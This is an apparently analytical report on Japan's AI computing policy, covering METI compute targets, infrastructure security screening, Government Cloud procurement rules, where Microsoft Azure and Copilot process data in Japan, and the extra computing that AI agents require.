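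METI's national target is about 60 exaflops of AI computing in Japan by March 2028, for use by a wide range of developers. That is nearly six systems of the size that SoftBank plans, or roughly 23,000 of the GPUs it would use. Suginoo (杉之尾), a METI official, presented the target at a cloud conference in 2024 and expected Japan to reach it through the subsidies and the expansion of ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI. JIPDEC's *令和7年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2025) ("METI's digital policies for fiscal 2025") records that METI said at a February 2025 seminar that supported projects would roughly meet the target, but that progress in generative AI made further support necessary.

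Any target in exaflops is limited because it measures how much computing Japan has, while what the country needs depends on how people use AI, which changes much faster than a plan for 2028. The target also doesn't account for who controls the machines, so 60 exaflops at Sakura would count the same as 60 exaflops under foreign management. Only the conditions on the subsidies distinguish the two.

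Some of the subsidised computing will probably reach customers through Microsoft. The "AI computing platform" that Miyakawa plans to open to Azure customers has the same name as the system SoftBank started in December with METI's support. METI can hardly object in principle, because its policy recommends that Japanese providers consider cooperating with leading foreign companies. The arrangement would still help SoftBank grow. It is less clear how much it would help ensure continuity, since either company could interrupt the service.

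### Screening of equipment and contractors

Under the infrastructure part of the Act, a power company, for example, must notify the ministry that oversees its industry before installing a new control system or hiring an outside firm to maintain it. Officials examine the supplier and the contractor to see whether someone abroad could use the equipment to disrupt the electricity supply. They may press the company to take precautions such as controlling who enters the rooms where its supplier develops the system, and the government can recommend or order changes.

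By July 2025 the government had designated 257 operators in 15 sectors. They submitted 972 notifications between May 2024, when the screening began, and March 2025. That is nearly four per operator in under a year, so the screening already affects a good deal of ordinary purchasing.

These rules don't treat data centres and cloud services as a separate sector, so Microsoft doesn't have to go through the screening simply because it builds a data centre near Tokyo or Osaka. The screening can still apply indirectly, when a designated operator runs important equipment in a cloud and the provider becomes a supplier or contractor. The expert panel wanted the government to pay more attention to such cases because infrastructure companies are moving their equipment to the cloud.

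The panel also recommended in January 2026 that the government study separate rules for the companies that run data centres and clouds. It cited the European Union, which makes such companies register, manage risks from their suppliers and report incidents, and Australia, which has similar rules. For Japan, the panel proposed measures against data leaks and losses, and a way for the government to learn where the country's data centres are and how they operate. The last proposal suggests that officials don't yet have all of this information.

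However, the panel worried that strict rules would discourage investment in new data centres, and the government left such rules out of the June amendment. When asked about data security in April, Onoda told the Diet that the government would keep studying it. Rules that protect data in the cloud can make it more expensive to build the capacity Japan wants.

The amendment adds healthcare to the screening, which could affect the Osaka hospital. A health ministry official told the Diet in May that the government expected to start with at least one hospital in each region and to have at least one in every prefecture about three years later, choosing mainly large, advanced hospitals. If the Osaka hospital is chosen, it will have to notify the government before it installs important equipment. The government could then examine the company that supplies its patient records system, or the cloud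 service that system runs on.

The legal purpose of this screening is to stop outsiders from disrupting essential services. Stealing patient records without interrupting medical care is not the harm the rules were written to prevent, although some of the precautions, such as tighter limits on system access, would also make that theft harder. The panel accepted that existing law may not protect sensitive personal data well enough for economic security.

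### Cyber defence and Microsoft's part in it

Japan passed a separate law on active cyber defence in May 2025. Digital Watch's *Japan passes landmark cyber defence bill* reported that the law allows the police and the armed forces to act against an attacker before an attack succeeds, and permits limited data collection to watch for threats. The main change for private companies is that operators of essential infrastructure must report attacks to the government. In return, the government is to share more information with companies and help them respond.

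The reporting duty applies to operators designated under the Act, so a company does not have to report attacks just because it provides cloud services. A designated bank must report an attack it discovers on its systems in Azure, but it may need Microsoft's help to find out what happened. The government therefore has a practical reason to cooperate with the big cloud providers, even where it cannot require them to report.

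Microsoft promised this kind of cooperation when it agreed to exchange threat intelligence with the National Cybersecurity Office. The intelligence might include the internet addresses that a group of attackers uses, or the pattern of new malicious software. Because Microsoft sees attacks on customers in many countries, it can recognise some of them before Japanese officials could. It also promised to use its experience to help Japan adopt AI and secure cloud services, which helps the government and also helps Microsoft sell its products.

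Microsoft cooperates with the National Police Agency through its Digital Crimes Unit, which works with police forces to take down the servers and websites that criminals use. In 2025 the unit worked with the agency and the Japan Cybercrime Control Center to help dismantle scam networks operating in India. Microsoft now plans to work with the Japanese police more often to identify and break up criminal infrastructure.

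Both promises extend existing relationships, and Microsoft's English release gives no staff numbers or measure of success for either. The cooperation should make Japanese systems somewhat safer from criminals and hostile states, which helps with confidentiality and continuity. But it gives Japan no new way to inspect Microsoft or to keep Azure running if Microsoft withdrew. It may also deepen the dependence that worries METI if Japanese officials come to rely on warnings only Microsoft can give.

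Powerful AI models have made this work more urgent. In May and June 2026, committees in both houses of the Diet attached a resolution to the economic security bill, naming Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an example of the risk from AI cyberattacks. They asked the government to consider whether the infrastructure screening could cope with that risk. Onoda said her office would get information about software vulnerabilities from the National Cybersecurity Office, use it in the screening, and where necessary send recommendations to companies that had already installed their equipment.

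### The state as a customer

The government can also impose conditions on cloud companies when it buys from them. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's shared computer systems, chooses a set of services called the Government Cloud for ministries, local governments and other public bodies. Since the law changed in December 2024, ministries have had to consider using it when they build a system, and local governments have had to make an effort to do so (Digital Agency, 2025). The agency applies the same criteria to Japanese and foreign companies, and it approved Microsoft's Azure long before the April pledge.

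The Digital Agency published its conditions for fiscal 2026 in *デジタル庁におけるガバメントクラウド等の整備のためのクラウドサービスの提供* (2025) ("Provision of cloud services for the Government Cloud"). Providers must store the government's data in Japan, encrypt it, and hand over access logs when the agency asks for them. As a rule, Japanese law governs the contract and disputes go to the Tokyo District Court. The data centres must be in distant parts of the country, such as the Tokyo and Osaka areas, so that one earthquake or power failure doesn't disable them all. A provider that wants to end a service should normally give at least a year's notice, and must return the data in a widely usable format before erasing its own copy.

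The rules deal with both confidentiality and continuity, in much more detail than the conditions for GPU subsidies. They protect Japan better against a provider that loses interest in the market than against a sudden cut-off. A year's notice is enough to move many systems, but if a provider broke the contract overnight, a judgment from the Tokyo court would come too late to keep a tax office open. The Digital Agency's draft guideline, *政府情報システムにおけるクラウドサービスの適切な利用に係る基本方針* (2025) ("Basic policy on the appropriate use of cloud services"), also includes advice for bodies that use foreign providers on exchange rates, a more ordinary risk of buying abroad.

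The rules allow one exception to storage in Japan. Some of the newest generative AI models run only in data centres abroad, and public bodies may still want to use them. The agency is therefore studying an "overseas AI inference environment", separate from the rest of the Government Cloud, in which officials could send requests to a foreign data centre that may process the data but not keep it permanently.

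The agency conditionally listed Sakura in November 2023 and gave it until March 2026 to meet 305 technical requirements. On 27 March 2026, Sakura Internet (2026) announced that the agency had confirmed all of them. The agency also chose Sakura for fiscal 2026, along with four American companies. Tanaka, Sakura's chief executive, called that second selection conditional but didn't name the condition. It may involve the agency's grace periods, which gave providers until September 2026 to meet the technical requirements and until March 2028 to bring their generative AI functions under the government's security assessment.

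*Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider* (2026), a Nippon.com report, says the government wanted a domestic provider for economic security. METI's reasons were partly commercial. In *参考資料* (2026) ("Reference materials"), a set of slides from March of that year, it argued that Japan should be able to build clouds autonomously and proposed that public bodies buy from domestic vendors early. Government contracts give these vendors the track record that Japanese customers like to see.

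Microsoft announced its plans with Sakura a week after Sakura's acceptance. Their joint Japanese release, attached to Sakura's *当社に関する一部報道について* (2026) ("On certain media reports about the company"), lists government bodies with confidential data among the customers who need such infrastructure. Sakura's new status should help win those customers, but it applies to Sakura's own cloud and wouldn't automatically extend to a joint service with Azure. Sakura also told investors that nothing concrete had been decided.

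The government's first official use of Sakura's cloud under the new arrangement is a trial in GENAI, an AI system for about 180,000 public employees. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a plan to run three Japanese language models there: tsuzumi 2 from NTT Data, Takane 32B from Fujitsu and PLaMo 2.0 Prime from Preferred Networks. The agency scheduled several rounds of tests between September and November 2026. In each, officials would see answers from two unidentified models and choose the one they preferred. Some answers would come from models GENAI already used, so the trial would compare the Japanese models with the existing ones.

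The agency says it wants to improve Japanese models with feedback from officials and to create steady demand for them through government purchasing. It planned to judge both the models and Sakura's cloud on usefulness, reliability and cost, and to use the results in deciding what to buy the following year. Confidentiality isn't among those criteria, presumably because Sakura had already met the Government Cloud's security requirements. The trial could therefore show whether Japanese AI is good enough to buy, but not whether it protects confidential information better than the foreign models officials already use.

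## How would AI processing be kept in Japan?

Microsoft's Japanese customers have three possible ways to keep AI processing in the country. They can rent models in Microsoft's own Japanese data centres, though only some models and settings keep the processing there. They can install Azure Local on their own machines. They may eventually be able to use Azure with GPUs that Sakura Internet or SoftBank operates. Takaichi singled out this last arrangement in April, when the companies had only started to discuss it.

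### Microsoft's own data centres

Suppose the Osaka hospital rents a model through Microsoft's Foundry platform. It has to choose a region for its records and also a "deployment type", which determines where the model runs. Microsoft's guide to these types lists three processing areas. With a global deployment, a doctor's request can go to any Azure region. With a data-zone deployment, it stays within a large zone such as the European Union. With a regional deployment, it stays near the place the hospital selected.

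Hamamoto (2026), in *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?*, counted the OpenAI models that customers could use through Japan East on 6 September 2026. Hamamoto works for TIMEWELL, a Japanese company whose own AI product runs on Amazon's cloud, and so isn't a neutral observer of Azure. But the figures come straight from Microsoft's documentation:

| Deployment type | Where Azure may process a request | Payment | Model versions in Japan East |
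|---|---|---|---|
| Global Standard | any Azure region | by amount of text | 37 |
| Data Zone Standard | any Asia-Pacific nation | by amount of text | 5, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Standard (regional) | Japan | by amount of text | 5, of which only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini write text |
| Regional Provisioned | Japan | for reserved capacity | 15, including GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 |

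The data zone is the easiest of these options to misunderstand. Microsoft opened its Asia-Pacific zone in July 2026. Before that, it had zones only for the United States and the European Union. It promised to keep processing "within the Asia-Pacific regions", but Hamamoto found no published list of the countries this covers, and Microsoft can add regions without notice. Customers can set up a data zone deployment from Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India, so a request from Osaka might well go to Chennai. Hamamoto met an IT manager at a manufacturing company who had circulated a document for approval stating that the data zone kept the company's data in Japan. The manager withdrew the document, corrected the explanation and kept the data zone.

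Regional deployments keep processing in Japan if Hamamoto is right about what Microsoft means by "geography". In the newer version of its guide, Microsoft says that it processes these requests within the customer's chosen geography and may move them between regions there. Hamamoto takes the geography to be Japan, so a request could move between Japan East and Japan West but not leave the country. However, a June version of Microsoft's page on model availability listed the geographies as the Americas, Europe, Asia Pacific, and the Middle East and Africa. This is probably loose wording, because the same page limited regional deployments to a single region. A hospital that needs processing to stay in Japan should still ask for its contract to name Japan.

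The June page also had no column for Japan West. If the hospital keeps its records there, each request for a letter would have to travel to Japan East and back. Both regions are in Japan, so this would not break a promise of domestic processing, but the letters would depend on both regions.

The main drawback of keeping processing in Japan is a narrower choice of models. GPT-4o can probably draft a decent discharge letter, and the hospital can pay for it by the amount of text. If it wants GPT-5.4, it has to reserve capacity, which makes more sense for a large hospital with steady demand than for a clinic that writes ten letters a day. A software company that wants GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialised for programming, can't keep the processing in Japan with either regional option.

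Microsoft offers new models in global deployments first, and regional deployments get them after varying delays. GPT-5.4, from early March 2026, was available in Japan East with reserved capacity by June, but GPT-5.5, from late April, was still unavailable there in September. Between June and September, the number of model versions available there with reserved capacity rose from 13 to 15, with the addition of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini. Availability changes within weeks, so some gaps may have closed by December.

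The choice of processing location also depends on who made the model. Foundry offers Anthropic's Claude models, but InfoQ (2026), an online magazine for software developers, reported in July that customers could choose only global processing or a United States zone for them. InfoQ also quoted a Reddit user whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude on Foundry for this reason. A Japanese bank with a strict rule on domestic processing would have the same problem.

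Even a customer that chooses a regional deployment can send data abroad by accident if an employee creates a global deployment to get the model they want, and nobody may notice for months. Hamamoto therefore recommends that companies block unwanted deployment types in Azure's settings instead of relying on a written rule, and Microsoft's guide includes an example. The guide also describes "instant access", a trial feature that lets developers call a model without creating a deployment, and Azure may process those requests in any region. A rule that blocks deployments would presumably not stop these requests, so the hospital would need to block the feature separately.

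Cost can also push work abroad. Microsoft charges half price for large batches of requests that can wait up to 24 hours, which would suit a hospital that wanted summaries of ten years of records. In June, Microsoft did not offer batch processing for regional deployments, so the hospital would have had to pay the full rate to keep that work in Japan.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most office workers are more likely to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, than a model their employer has set up in Foundry. In its April release, Microsoft said that 94 per cent of companies in the Nikkei 225 index use Copilot. The location where Copilot runs may therefore matter more for everyday work than the plans with Sakura and SoftBank.

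In older documentation, Microsoft explained that Copilot sent requests to the closest data centres but could also send them to other regions. In 2025, Microsoft promised to let customers in Japan, Australia, India and the United Kingdom have Copilot process their requests in their own country by the end of that year. It planned to add eleven more countries in 2026.

The promise applies only "under normal operations", so Microsoft may be able to send requests abroad during a failure or a surge in demand. It also covers only prompts and responses for models that run on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. It would apparently not apply if Copilot used another company's model to answer a question.

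It is not certain that the option started in Japan on time. The German technology site heise online described it as "currently available in only four countries" in *Microsoft: "Sovereign Data Processing" for M365 Copilot Coming in 2026*, and Japan is presumably one of them. But Microsoft's own announcement and the December issue of Technology Magazine (2025) still used the future tense. The deadline passed almost a year ago and Microsoft had good reason to meet it, so Japanese customers probably have the option. A company that needs domestic processing should still get written confirmation.

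Storage is better documented than processing. Microsoft says customers in Japan can get a commitment, subject to conditions, on where Copilot stores their prompts and answers. For companies that pay to store data in several countries, the location depends on who is using Copilot. For example, if an engineer in Canada asks Copilot to rewrite a paragraph in a document that their Japanese employer stores in Tokyo, the document stays in Japan, but Microsoft stores the paragraph and the suggested rewrites in Canada.

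### Azure with Japanese GPUs

In the joint release of 3 April, Sakura and Microsoft Japan described an idea for letting customers keep "assets such as language models" in Japan and run them on Sakura's GPUs from within Azure. Azure would supply the application layer, user interface, management functions and surrounding services.

At the Osaka hospital, Azure would provide the doctor's screen and the program that assembles each request, while Sakura's chips would generate the letter. The hospital's IT staff would also use Azure to give a new doctor access or check how much computing the hospital had used. These tasks are handled by the control plane, the software that manages a cloud service's identity, permissions, configuration, monitoring and billing.

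Azure's management software, or control plane, may not need to read the patient's record, but if it fails or Microsoft suspends the hospital's account, the system may stop producing letters. The joint release doesn't specify where this software would run or whether "assets such as language models" include the doctors' requests, the finished letters and the records of who asked for them.

Other descriptions go further. Microsoft promises in its English release that data residency "remains in Japan", which should at least cover customers' stored data. According to the Jiji story that ran in The Nation, Azure users would "complete their data processing" on the partners' infrastructure. That would keep inference in Japan but would not determine where customers sign in or where Microsoft keeps its logs.

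The plan seems aimed at organisations that bring their own models. The joint release refers to customers developing, running and managing their own AI models and systems, and does not offer OpenAI's models on Sakura's machines. A developer of Japanese language models could therefore use the service fairly easily. The hospital would first have to find a model it was allowed to install, perhaps one of the Japanese models in the Digital Agency's trial if the developer would license it. Renting a model through Foundry would be much less work.

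### From "will offer" to an actual service

Microsoft wrote in English that domestic providers "will offer" GPU computing through Azure. In a Japanese release the same day, Microsoft Japan and Sakura said only that they had started to consider joint development, and noted that the service's form and technical specifications could change. Sakura told investors in the accompanying filing that talks were under way but nothing specific had been decided.

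The Japanese version is the better guide to how far the plan had got. As a listed company, Sakura had good reason to be careful when describing a possible deal to its shareholders, especially on a day when its share price rose by 20 per cent. Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary also put its name to the cautious wording, so Sakura's caution alone can't explain it.

The arrangement with SoftBank was apparently at a similar stage. A SoftBank release like Sakura's is not easy to find, but a news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that SoftBank and Microsoft Japan were "in discussions" about a joint solution that would let Azure customers use SoftBank's AI computing platform directly. Miyakawa sounded more certain in Microsoft's English release, saying customers "will be able to" do so.

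It is unclear whether either arrangement had reached customers by December 2026. No launch announcement is known, and Sakura had promised to publish any important development promptly, so a full launch would probably have become public. A small trial with a few chosen customers could easily have started without an announcement. Until one of the companies announces a service that customers can buy, both arrangements are best treated as plans.

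Both partners have made progress with their own GPU services, which are easy to confuse with the plan for Azure. In May, SoftBank (2026) announced AI Data Center GPU Cloud, a service for training and running models in its Japanese data centres. It began a trial version the same day and planned a full launch in October, though it is unclear whether that launch took place. The service runs on the same type of NVIDIA system as the subsidised platform SoftBank started in December 2025, but SoftBank manages it with its own software, Infrinia AI Cloud OS, and did not mention Azure in the announcement.

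SoftBank also has a cloud service built with Oracle, another American company. In April, less than two weeks after Smith's visit, SoftBank (2026) announced that from June the service's customers would be able to use Sarashina, a Japanese language model from its subsidiary SB Intuitions. It advertised the combination to companies and local governments that wanted AI "with data sovereignty". This gave some of Microsoft's potential customers an alternative with a model already included.

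Sakura's own product is AI Engine Private Edition. According to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet launches dedicated generative AI platform for enterprises*, Sakura hosts a customer's model on GPUs in a dedicated environment, and the customer's programs send requests to it over a network. Sakura sets up the infrastructure, monitors it and deals with faults. The hospital could use this service to run a model in Japan without waiting for the arrangement with Azure.

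These products show that the partners can run AI on Japanese GPUs without Microsoft. Azure would mainly add convenience, since many organisations already keep their documents and accounts with Microsoft and would not have to learn another system. That convenience comes from the application and management layers, and the companies have not specified where those layers would be located.

### Azure Local and GitHub

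Azure Local gives the customer the most physical control. If the hospital ran it in its basement with no connection to the public cloud, a request for a letter would have no network route out of the hospital's system. The hospital could still apply the same kinds of rules and permissions as in the public cloud.

The hospital would have to do much more of the work itself. It would need to pay for GPUs, keep spare parts and employ people who can repair the system at night. Without a connection, it would also need another way to bring in software updates. A large manufacturer with secret designs may find this worthwhile, but a medium-sized hospital would probably struggle to justify it for discharge letters.

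Microsoft's April release says that customers can run "mission-critical workloads" on Azure Local while disconnected, but it does not name any AI models or give the size of model that the system can handle. The hospital therefore can't assume that a model it rents through Foundry would also run on its own servers.

The Japanese option for GitHub Enterprise Cloud covers only the storage of program code and related data. The release contains no commitment that GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write that code, will process data in Japan.

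### One request, step by step

When a doctor in Osaka clicks a button to draft a discharge letter, the software uses several services, each of which may run in a different place. In the table, "open" means that neither Azure's deployment type nor the joint release with Sakura establishes where a service runs, although a customer's contract might.

| Step | Azure with a regional deployment | Azure with Sakura's GPUs, as planned | Azure Local, disconnected |
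|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | open | open | on site |
| Retrieval | Japan, if the hospital sets it up there | open | on site |
| Inference | Japan | Japan | on site |
| Logging | Japan for stored requests and answers, open for other records | open | on site |
| Safety monitoring | Japan for stored data, open for human review | open | on site, if there is any |
| Technical support | open | open | on site, unless the hospital sends data out |

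The doctor first signs in. Many organisations that use Microsoft's services handle sign-ins through Entra ID, which checks who a user is. Kyoto University's *What happens to the data entered into Microsoft products*, for example, explains that the university's members use Entra ID and that what they enter into AI features goes to Microsoft's servers outside the university. A sign-in can reveal who was working and when, though it doesn't contain the patient's diagnosis. Azure's deployment types apply to the requests sent to a model and its answers, so choosing a regional one doesn't change where the sign-in takes place.

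Next, software retrieves the relevant parts of the patient's record. The hospital could use Azure AI Search, which customers can create in a region they choose. Searching by meaning as well as by exact words requires an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Three of the five models that Japan East offers regionally without reserved capacity are embedding models, so the hospital can keep the whole retrieval step in Japan. If the hospital used Sakura's GPUs, retrieval would presumably be one of Azure's "surrounding services". The hospital might be able to place it in a Japanese region, but the companies haven't said so.

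The request then reaches the model. The published designs are clearest about this step. A regional deployment keeps inference in Japan, and Sakura runs its GPUs in its own Japanese data centres.

Logging comes after the answer and may involve several kinds of record. The hospital may keep the request and the draft so that a doctor can check them later. Microsoft promises to store such data in the customer's chosen geography, even for a global deployment. But a cloud company also needs records of how much text the hospital processed, how long the model took and whether anything failed. The deployment type does not determine where Microsoft sends those records. Some may be sensitive, because an error message can include part of the text that caused the error.

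Safety monitoring could expose more of the patient's information. AI companies check for harmful use of their models, and a letter about an overdose or an assault could trigger an automatic warning even though the doctor has done nothing wrong. According to Hamamoto's reading of Microsoft's privacy documentation, Azure stores the data for this monitoring in the customer's geography, but that does not establish where a person reviewing a flagged letter would be. InfoQ reports that Claude's safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's own reviewers, outside Azure. If the hospital ran its own model on Sakura's GPUs, it is unclear whether Microsoft, Sakura or the hospital would monitor its use.

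The last step happens only when something goes wrong. If letters start to come back empty, an engineer may need remote access to the system and may see patient data while fixing it. Microsoft has promised European customers that it will store and process all their data only in the EU. Technology Magazine reported that, under a programme called Data Guardian, only Microsoft staff who live in Europe control remote access to its systems there. Microsoft's April release for Japan contains no similar promise about support staff.

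Sakura's engineers would presumably maintain the GPUs in the joint service, as they do for Private Edition, while Microsoft's engineers would maintain Azure. If a fault arose between the two systems, both teams might have to trace a patient's request through them, and Microsoft's engineers might do so from outside Japan.

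## What capacity do AI agents need in eastern and western Japan?

Microsoft has not published the capacity of its Japanese data centres, so outsiders can't say how much more it would need for AI agents. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, calling models and tools repeatedly. One long task can take tens or hundreds of times as much computing as a single question, so demand in Japan could grow quickly even if few more people start using AI. To meet that demand inside the country, Microsoft needs electricity, sites and chips as well as money.

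### Japan East and Japan West

Japan East is in the Tokyo area and Japan West is in the Osaka area, roughly 400 kilometres away. Microsoft treats them as a pair, and a customer in one can keep a second copy of its data in the other. As with the Government Cloud, one earthquake is unlikely to disable both because they are so far apart, though a very large one on the Nankai Trough, a fault off the Pacific coast, could do severe damage in Osaka and some damage much further east.

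The two cities are also on different electricity grids. Eastern Japan's grid runs at 50 hertz and western Japan's at 60, and the converter stations between them can carry only about 2 gigawatts. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami knocked out power stations in the east, western Japan could send little power, and Tokyo's power company imposed rolling blackouts. But the separation helps data centres, since a power shortage in one half of the country need not spread to the other.

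Microsoft (2025) advised customers in a blog post on its Asian data centres to spread their work over several regions, for resilience and to cope with peaks in demand. The advice is sensible, though it also helps Microsoft sell more cloud services, and it is harder to follow for AI than for storage. Microsoft's June list of models left out Japan West, so the Osaka hospital could keep its records in both regions and still be unable to generate discharge letters if Japan East failed. Microsoft has not disclosed how it divides its GPUs between the two regions.

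Keeping AI running after a whole region fails would be expensive. If each region can handle 100 agent tasks at once and is running 80, a failure in Japan East would leave Japan West with 160 tasks and room for 100. For either region to cover for the other, each could normally run no more than 50 tasks, leaving half of all the GPUs idle. Microsoft could use the spare machines for work that can wait, such as summarizing old records, and stop that work in an emergency. A third region would also help, because each could then run at two-thirds of its capacity, but Microsoft is not known to be planning one in Japan.

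### Where the claim about agents came from

According to one version of the April story, Microsoft is adding computing for AI agents in both eastern and western Japan. Neither Microsoft's English release nor Jiji Press mentioned the two regions or agents.

The part about agents may come from Nikkei. AllMind AI's summary, headed *Microsoft to invest $10 bln in Japan data centres, Nikkei reports*, lists "support for autonomous AI workloads", presumably meaning agents, among the plan's aims. But software wrote the summary, and Newsquawk's account of Nikkei's report did not include that aim.

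The claim that Microsoft will expand both of its regions in Japan has no clear source. It may come from Nikkei's own article, or somebody may have inferred it from the fact that Microsoft has two regions there. The inference is reasonable, but Microsoft could also put nearly all the new machines in one region.

A separate SoftBank project may have added to the confusion. Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports*, from March 2025, describes SoftBank's plan to turn a closed Sharp television-panel factory in Osaka, in western Japan, into a data centre for AI agents developed with OpenAI. That plan came a year before Microsoft's pledge.

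### Why agents use more computing

Suppose the Osaka hospital replaces its letter-writing tool with an agent. The old tool sent the model about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and got a letter back. The agent reads the record, requests the latest blood tests, checks the patient's medicines for interactions, drafts the letter, and finds and corrects a mistake. Each step is a new call to the model. The model doesn't retain earlier calls, so the software usually resends the whole history each time, along with whatever the last step added.

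If the agent starts with *c* tokens and each step adds *d*, the first call reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *d*, and the last of *n* calls reads *c* + *d*(*n* − 1). Together, the calls read this many tokens:

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. They assume a starting context of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more at each step.

| Model calls | Tokens read | Multiple of one 2,000-token question |
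|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 65,000 | 32.5 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | 662.5 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | 2,575 |

With 50 calls, the starting context accounts for 100,000 of the 1,325,000 tokens. The other 1,225,000 come from rereading the growing history, and this part rises with the square of the number of calls. In their June presentation, Hode and Kato of IDC Japan estimated that one request to an agent leads to 10 to 100 model calls. Going from 10 calls to 100 increases the input in this example 79-fold.

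Caching removes much of the repetition. The provider stores the model's earlier calculations on the history, so the model fully processes only the new text in each call. With perfect caching, the 50-call agent would process 51,000 tokens in full and reuse stored results for the other 1,274,000. If a reused token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the task costs as much as about 178,000 new tokens. That is 87 per cent less than without caching, but still 89 times the input cost of one question.

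The saving is limited because stored results take up memory, which is also scarce on GPUs, and help only if the next call reaches machines that can access them quickly. If Azure moved a half-finished task from Tokyo to Osaka, the machines there would probably have to reprocess its whole history.

Splitting the task also saves tokens. Five smaller agents that make 10 calls each would read 325,000 tokens in total, about a quarter of what one agent reads in 50 calls, because none of them has to read the full history. Someone still has to combine their work, and an agent that sees only the blood tests may miss a problem with the medicines.

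The hospital could also send simple steps to a cheaper model. If that model handled 80 per cent of the tokens at a tenth of the price, the bill would fall by 72 per cent. The hospital wouldn't get the full savings from both this and caching, however, because one model can't use the results stored for another. A customer that insists on processing in Japan has fewer cheap models to choose from.

AI agents need ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as GPUs, because CPUs do the work when an agent searches a database or runs a program. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft cloud executive, said that new AI tools depend more and more on CPUs, so GPUs alone don't make good AI infrastructure, according to 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW* ("Computing shortage forces AI expansion"), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report from September 2026.

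For Microsoft's planners in Japan, the share of requests that go to agents may matter more than the number of users. If 5 per cent of all requests became 50-call tasks and the rest stayed single questions, the total load would rise to about 5.4 times its original level with good caching, and about 34 times without caching. A forecast based on the number of users would miss nearly all of this growth.

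### How much demand is there in Japan?

Microsoft has published the most optimistic figures. In April it reported that nearly one in five working-age people in Japan used generative AI, compared with about one in six worldwide. In July its Japanese subsidiary reported that 87 per cent of Nikkei 225 companies used AI agents, according to the trade news site クラウド Watch's *日経225企業の87％がAIエージェント活用、カギは「組織の再設計」* (2026). A week later, クラウド Watch quoted Tsusaka, the subsidiary's president, as saying that the spread of AI in Japan was accelerating even by world standards.

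These figures are useful but are a weak guide to how much computing people need. Eighty-seven per cent of the index is about 196 companies, and a company with one agent in its accounts department might count the same as one with thousands. Microsoft also sells agents, so it has an interest in defining use broadly.

IDC's figures suggest most companies are at an earlier stage. In its February 2026 survey of 551 organisations, only 22 per cent made full-scale or advanced use of their own data in AI. Another 44 per cent used it in part, 20 per cent only in trials and 12 per cent not at all. An agent that can't reach a company's records can do little for it, so many of the agents in Microsoft's count are probably doing small jobs. The two surveys are compatible because the Nikkei 225 contains Japan's largest companies and IDC asked a narrower question.

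IDC also predicted in December 2025 that the world's 2,000 largest companies would use ten times as many agents by 2027, and that the resulting load of tokens and software requests would grow a thousandfold. Yet it forecasts that spending on AI servers in Japan will grow by about 11.3 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030, reaching only 1.7 times its 2025 level.

Part of the explanation is that computing is getting cheaper. Hode and Kato described the cost of a token falling to one three-hundredth in two years, through better choices of model and economies of scale. At that price, a thousandfold increase in tokens would raise spending only 3.3 times. The two forecasts also cover different companies and years, so they needn't match. Still, if agents spread as fast as IDC expects, its server forecast for Japan looks low.

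### Which work has to be done in Japan?

A developer can train a Japanese language model wherever power is cheap, then copy the finished model to Tokyo or Osaka. Training has to stay in Japan mainly when the data are too sensitive to send abroad or when the developer wants a domestic company to run the machines. The case for keeping inference (running the trained model) in Japan is stronger because customers send the model new information every day. The hospital's agent, for instance, would handle patients' records at almost every step.

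IDC expects Japanese spending on servers for inference to overtake spending on training in 2027 and to reach about 60 per cent of the total by 2030. SoftBank News (2026) likewise described a shift from training models to using them. Training would still account for about 40 per cent in 2030, so a good part of the demand for AI servers in Japan could in principle go elsewhere.

METI's *AI時代のデータセンター整備について* (2026) ("Developing data centres for the AI era") gives two reasons why some work needs computers in Japan: data security and quick responses. Quick responses are a weak reason for office agents. If a trip to the American west coast and back adds a tenth of a second, 50 calls add five seconds to a task that may take several minutes. But a factory robot that must react to a falling part can't wait that long. For the hospital, data security is by far the better reason.

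METI also put Japan's market for cloud services and data centres at about ¥4 trillion, growing by more than 20 per cent a year. At 20 per cent, it would double in under four years. The ¥4 trillion figure includes ordinary storage and software as well as AI, so it doesn't measure the capacity agents need. But all of these services compete for the same sites and electricity.

### Power and sites

METI named two obstacles to the growth of data centres, a grid that needs reinforcing and a shortage of low-carbon electricity. It did not say how long a new data centre must wait for a connection, and a national average would be little guide to the wait at a particular site, which depends on the lines and substations nearby. METI's short-term answer is "welcome zone maps", which show developers where the power companies can start supplying electricity early.

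For the longer term, METI wants to build power lines first and bring data centres to them. Regions applied for this support between December 2025 and February 2026. The government shortlisted the promising ones in April and planned a final decision around the summer. This should speed up building in the chosen places, but it will help Microsoft less if those places are far from its existing data centre regions.

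NTT West's plans give a rough idea of how long it takes to build a data centre. In July, クラウド Watch reported that the telecommunications company would open new AI data centres in Fukuoka in fiscal 2029 and in Osaka in fiscal 2031. Those fiscal years begin in April, so the waits are at least nearly three years and nearly five years. If Microsoft had started from nothing in Osaka in April 2026 and taken as long as NTT West, its data centre would have opened after its four-year investment ended. Microsoft will probably have to spend much of the money on sites it has already secured, or on space in other companies' buildings.

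SoftBank planned to pay about ¥100 billion for the Sharp factory in Osaka and part of its land, and to start a 150-megawatt data centre there in 2026. The factory once made television panels, so it probably had a large electricity supply, which would explain some of its appeal. It is unclear whether the centre has opened.

If each GPU of the type SoftBank uses needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a large 150-megawatt data centre could run about 75,000 of them. METI's national target of 60 exaflops by March 2028 would need about 23,000 GPUs, or 46 megawatts, which is less than a third of that centre's capacity. That is a modest amount of computing if agents become common.

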